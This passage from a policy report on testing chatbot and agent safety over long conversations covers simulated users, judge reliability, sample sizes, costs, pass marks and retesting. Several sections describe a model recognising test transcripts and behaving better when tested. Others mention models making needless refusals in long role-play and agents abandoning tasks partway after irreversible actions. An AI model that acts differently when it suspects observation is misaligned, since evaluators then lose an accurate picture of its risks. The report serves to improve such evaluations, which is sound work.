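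After problems with a long-running agent, OpenAI concluded that evaluations should reflect the distribution and length of the tasks a model performs in real use. A company could therefore test a short conversation, one of median length, and one longer than 99% of conversations on the relevant subject. It could also be required to test the longest conversation its product allows, or to state publicly that it makes no claim about safety beyond a certain length.

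Hsieh and colleagues suggest that an average over several lengths should ideally weight each length by how often people use it. This makes sense for comparing models' overall usefulness, but in a safety evaluation it would hide late failures like those in the test case. A safety standard should therefore require a separate result for each length.

### Asking the same thing early and late

Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked the same question early and late in a dialogue, a method they call dialogue conditioning. They generated each long dialogue once and reused it for every question, which took much less computation than holding a new conversation each time. Each model also produced its own side of the dialogue, so it didn't have to continue from another model's replies.

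A drawback of this method is that the user's messages were fixed in advance. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises benchmarks with pre-written messages for producing shallow and unnatural conversations. A standard could require fixed dialogues to measure the effect of length, and a smaller number of unscripted conversations to check that the results reflect real use.

Even identical questions don't guarantee a fair comparison, since a long conversation may contain information that the short one lacks, but testers could put the same disclosure into both. In the short conversation, the user would mention suicidal thoughts and then ask about medicine doses. In one long version, the disclosure would come at turn 5 and the question at turn 200, with ordinary conversation in between. In another, both would come at the end. If the chatbot failed only when the disclosure came early, it probably lost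 track of the information. If it failed in both long versions but not the short one, its judgement probably got worse as the conversation grew longer.

The content of the rest of the conversation also affects the results. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing a character became more likely to refuse harmless requests when the conversation was about that character, but not when it was about practical tasks. In tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, agents became substantially less accurate when filler text came after the task description. A standard should therefore specify several kinds of history, such as practical help, an emotional conversation and persistent pressure, and require separate results for each.

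The standard must also list the behaviours to score, including needless refusals and unsafe replies. Testers need to check whether the model can still recall what the user told it. For agents, Hadeliya and colleagues distinguish refusing a harmful task before starting it from refusing partway through. An agent that stops halfway may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

### Whether the simulated user is realistic

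Any test with enough long conversations will have to rely largely on simulated users, who tend to be easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. A test that relies on such users might never include someone who contradicts himself, loses his temper or hints at a plan without stating it.

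Testers should also score the simulated user's messages. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model became less careful or the user became more persuasive. Salmani and Lewis scored these messages and found that they generally became less openly harmful as the conversation went on, while the model's replies kept getting worse. The decline was therefore unlikely to be explained by the messages becoming more harmful. But Salmani and Lewis point out that a message that looks harmless by itself can still serve a harmful goal.

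A model may also recognise that it is talking to a simulator. Researchers measure this with a realism win rate, which is how often the model, shown a test transcript and a real one, picks the test as more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, raised the average rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

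In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each of the auditor's messages before the auditor sent it. The rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They also let the auditor take 235 turns across several branches and selected the most realistic branch. For two of the three models tested, that branch was no more realistic than an ordinary audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest this may be because the selected branches were three to five times as long as ordinary audits.

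If longer tests are easier to recognise, a model could behave better late in a test for that reason alone, and the test would understate the danger of long conversations. Testers should therefore report realism at each length. They can't yet be expected to reach 50%, so a standard could require testers to report the figure without setting a minimum.

Making a test more realistic can also make its result harder to interpret. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers rewrote seeds so that opportunities to misbehave came later and were less obvious, and some models then missed them. A model that has not misbehaved by turn 200 may have resisted an opportunity or never noticed one, which is another reason to test its recall.

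### Whether the judge can be trusted at length

A judge model whose error rates change with conversation length can seriously distort a comparison between short and long conversations, while constant error rates distort it only slightly. Suppose a judge flags every unsafe reply but also wrongly flags 1% of safe replies in short conversations and 5% in long ones. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time at both lengths would then appear to fail about 2% of the time in short conversations and 6% in long ones.

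Judges raise false alarms and miss violations. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with memory, compared a judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of replies with human annotations. The judge caught 95% to 100% of the problems, but only 50% to 69% of its alarms were correct. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), some judges often missed subtle violations that researchers had inserted into multi-turn transcripts.

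A standard can't use one formula to correct for the effect of text length on a model judge's accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that judges became less accurate as texts got longer in some datasets but not in others. The practical solution is for people to score a random sample at each length, without knowing the judge's verdicts, and for the company to publish how often they agreed with the judge.

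*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides a judge's reliability into four parts: its agreement with correct labels, its resistance to biases such as a preference for longer answers, whether several judges make independent mistakes, and whether outsiders can audit the procedure. The last part includes what the software does when it can't interpret the judge's output. A program that silently counted such cases as safe would lower the reported failure rate. A standard could require companies to report on each part.

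Ahlqvist and colleagues found that a judge matched human labels better when it scored dimensions one at a time rather than all at once. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* warns that the judge's context window must hold the whole transcript, including any branches the auditor abandoned.

### How many conversations the test needs

The main quantity in such a standard would be the gap, which is the failure rate at length L minus the failure rate at short length:

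G(L) = f(L) − f(short)

In the test case the gap is 9 percentage points, which takes about 100 conversations at each length to detect, as calculated earlier. In general, the number needed at each length is

n ≈ 7.85 × [f(short)(1 − f(short)) + f(L)(1 − f(L))] / G²

This assumes 80% power and a 5% significance level, which means one false alarm in 20 tests when there is no gap. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 conversations at each length. This gap is only a ninth as large, and halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed, though the lower failure rates reduce that number somewhat.

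Suppose a tester runs 100 short conversations and 100 long ones, and gets the expected one failure in the short ones and ten in the long ones. The gap is 9 percentage points, give or take about 6. This would show that the chatbot gets worse in long conversations, but not whether the true gap is 4 points or 14.

A chatbot that sometimes fails can also pass every test run by chance. One that fails in 1% of conversations would get through 300 independent conversations without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049), so zero failures in 300 runs is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. As a rule of thumb, after n runs without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 3/n.

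These calculations assume that the results are independent, but results from the same long dialogue are correlated. If a tester asks m questions after each dialogue and the results within a dialogue have a correlation of r, the required number of replies grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With five questions per dialogue and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the tester would need 180 replies from 36 dialogues instead of 100 independent replies. Without this adjustment, a company could generate one convenient dialogue, ask 1,000 questions after it, and report a very small margin of error.

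The gap also doesn't measure the harm that builds up at a constant failure rate. If a chatbot has a 0.1% chance of failing at every turn, its gap is zero, but it has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 200 turns (1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18). To keep that chance below 1%, the chatbot could fail only about once in 20,000 turns. A standard should therefore require reporting both the failure rate at each length and the share of conversations with at least one failure.

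### What the test would cost

Because the model rereads the history at every turn, it processes about 8 million tokens over a conversation of 200 turns (400 × 200 × 201 / 2). The simulated user processes about the same number. The total is about 1.6 billion tokens for 100 conversations and about 37 billion for 2,300.

At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, this would cost about $4,800 for the smaller test and $110,000 for the larger one, excluding the text the models write. Nearly all of the input is repeated text, which many providers process at a discount. If they charged a tenth of the normal price for repeated text, the totals would fall to about $500 and $12,000.

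Dialogue conditioning saves more because, once a long dialogue exists, each further question uses only 80,000 tokens for the tested model and another 80,000 for a judge that reads everything, which costs about 50 cents. The 36 dialogues in the earlier example would cost about $1,700 at the full price, and the 180 questions about $90. Longer replies would raise all these figures. The longest dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens in just over 100 rounds, so 200 turns could be up to nearly three times as long as assumed here.

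Human checking could easily cost more than the computing. At 250 words a minute, a person needs four hours to read a 60,000-word conversation, so 100 of them would take 400 hours. A standard could let reviewers read only the earlier disclosure and the final exchanges in most conversations, and the full transcript in a random few. The cost of the basic test is trivial for a large developer and manageable for many small ones, but the more sensitive test could burden a start-up.

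### Thresholds, retests and publication

A pass mark could limit the failure rate at each length, the gap between short and long results, or the ratio between them. Each can go wrong if used alone. A chatbot that gave unsafe replies 20% of the time at every length would pass a limit on the gap. The chatbot in the test case would pass NoLiMa's mark of 85%, because its rate of safe replies fell from 99% to 90%, which is 91% of the original rate, even though unsafe replies became ten times as common. A standard that set pass marks would need one for the late failure rate and another for the gap.

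A limit on the failure rate makes sense only if everyone uses the same test items. Absolute scores in Petri depend on how many seeds give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary. Differences between models tested on the same seeds are more meaningful. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) supports this for a second tool, SimpleAudit, and finds that the choice of auditor model was the largest source of variation remaining in such comparisons. Testers would therefore have to use the same auditor model at every context length and before and after each update.

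The standard must also list the events that require a retest. These should include changes to the model, the system prompt, the classifiers, the memory or the method of compaction, since several of these have altered behaviour before. A larger context window should also require a retest, because it lets users go beyond the lengths already tested. Retesting at a fixed interval, perhaps every three months, would catch changes that the company did not know it had made.

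A company that ran a test at 5% significance every week would expect two or three false alarms a year, even if nothing changed. It could respond to an alarm by repeating the test with new conversations before withdrawing an update, as long as it published both results.

OpenAI also warns that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so companies need to add test items after incidents. But Meridian Labs cautions that changing the scoring rules invalidates comparisons with earlier results unless testers rescore both the old and new transcripts. Companies should therefore keep a core of unchanged items and store old transcripts so they can be rescored. Storing transcripts creates little privacy risk if the users were simulated.

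At a minimum, companies would have to publish the exact version tested, the number of conversations and failures at each length, the auditor and judge models, and the lengths they did not test. They should also publish every run. If the limit for late failures were 5% and a chatbot's true rate were 8%, it would still have five or fewer failures in 100 conversations nearly one time in five. A company that could discard bad results would therefore soon pass by repeating the test.

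The table sets out one possible specification. No standards body has adopted it, and the evidence supports some parts much better than others.

| Choice | Possible requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The full product, and the bare model if other companies can build on it | Evidence that prompts and summaries change behaviour; testing both is a proposal |
| Length | Results at about 5, 50 and 200 turns, also stated in tokens and hours | Evidence that some models change with length; the three points are a proposal |
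| Content | Practical, emotional and adversarial histories | Evidence that content changes the result |
| Comparison | Same question and same disclosure at every length | Evidence for repeating the question; moving the disclosure is a proposal |
| Behaviours | Unsafe replies, needless refusals, recall of earlier facts | Evidence that refusal rates alone mislead |
| Simulated user | Comparison with real people, realism reported at each length | Evidence of the problem; nobody has an agreed minimum |
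| Judge | People check a sample at each length | Evidence that judges err; the size of the sample is open |
| Sample | 100 independent conversations per length, 2,300 to detect a rise from 1% to 2% | Calculation |
| Threshold | Limits on both the late failure rate and the gap | Proposal |
| Retest | After listed changes, and every three months | Evidence that such changes matter; the interval is a proposal |
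| Publication | All runs, with versions, counts and untested lengths | Proposal |

### Pass marks or disclosure

People who favour pass marks can argue that published figures change little if nobody has to act on them. Someone in crisis will not compare failure rates before opening a chatbot. A pass mark would also give a regulator a clear reason to intervene before anyone was hurt.

The case against pass marks is that nobody can yet justify a particular number. There is no evidence that 5% is an acceptable rate of unsafe replies late in a conversation, or that a gap of 3 points is tolerable but 4 is not.

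For now, compulsory disclosure with a threshold that triggers an investigation instead of a ban is easier to defend. Regulators could require the company to explain the cause of any statistically reliable gap, whatever its size, and what it would do about it. After a year or two of results from many products, they would know what good products achieve and could set a pass mark on that basis.

### Public or secret tests

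Public tests let outsiders find mistakes and repeat the measurements. They also let developers train on the answers, perhaps unintentionally, since public test items tend to end up in training data. Publishing tests on dangerous subjects could also help someone cause harm. Salmani and Lewis released their method and overall results but withheld the prompts, the unsafe replies and the full conversations, so readers can't judge how representative the prompts were. This matters because there were only two prompts.

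Test questions are also hard to keep secret. When an outside tester sends a question to a chatbot through the company's servers, the company could in principle record it. The questions would have to be replaced regularly, or the company would have to let evaluators run them on a system it could not log.

A standards body could compromise by following RULER, whose software generates new examples from published settings, so everyone can know the method without knowing the next set of questions. The body could publish the types of user, subject and history, and generate new details for each official test. Because new items vary in difficulty, it would also need a fixed, secret set of items, kept by an independent organisation, to compare results from year to year. Anthropic cited a similar need for independence when it handed Petri to Meridian Labs, saying that people should see Petri's results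 as neutral.

### One standard or one for each use

A coding agent and a counselling chatbot fail in different ways. The agent can recover much of what a summary drops by rereading its files, and its most serious failure may be an action it can't undo. The chatbot depends much more on what the person told it earlier. Salmani and Lewis argue that any benchmark used to show compliance should specify which conditions of real use it represents. A single standard would be simpler to enforce and would let buyers compare products, but no single set of conversations could represent both the agent and the chatbot.

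Separate standards would fit better but could leave gaps. If each standard depended on the intended use, as the EU's high-risk rules do, a general chatbot might not have to meet any of the demanding ones, even if many people used it for therapy.

A standard with a common core and additional parts for particular uses would avoid most of this. The core would define a turn, specify how to calculate the gap, and set the sample sizes and publication rules. Each additional part would contain the test conversations and the behaviours to score for one use, such as counselling or coding. How people actually use a product could determine which parts apply. If many people in crisis talked to a general chatbot, its provider would have to run the counselling tests, however it described the product.
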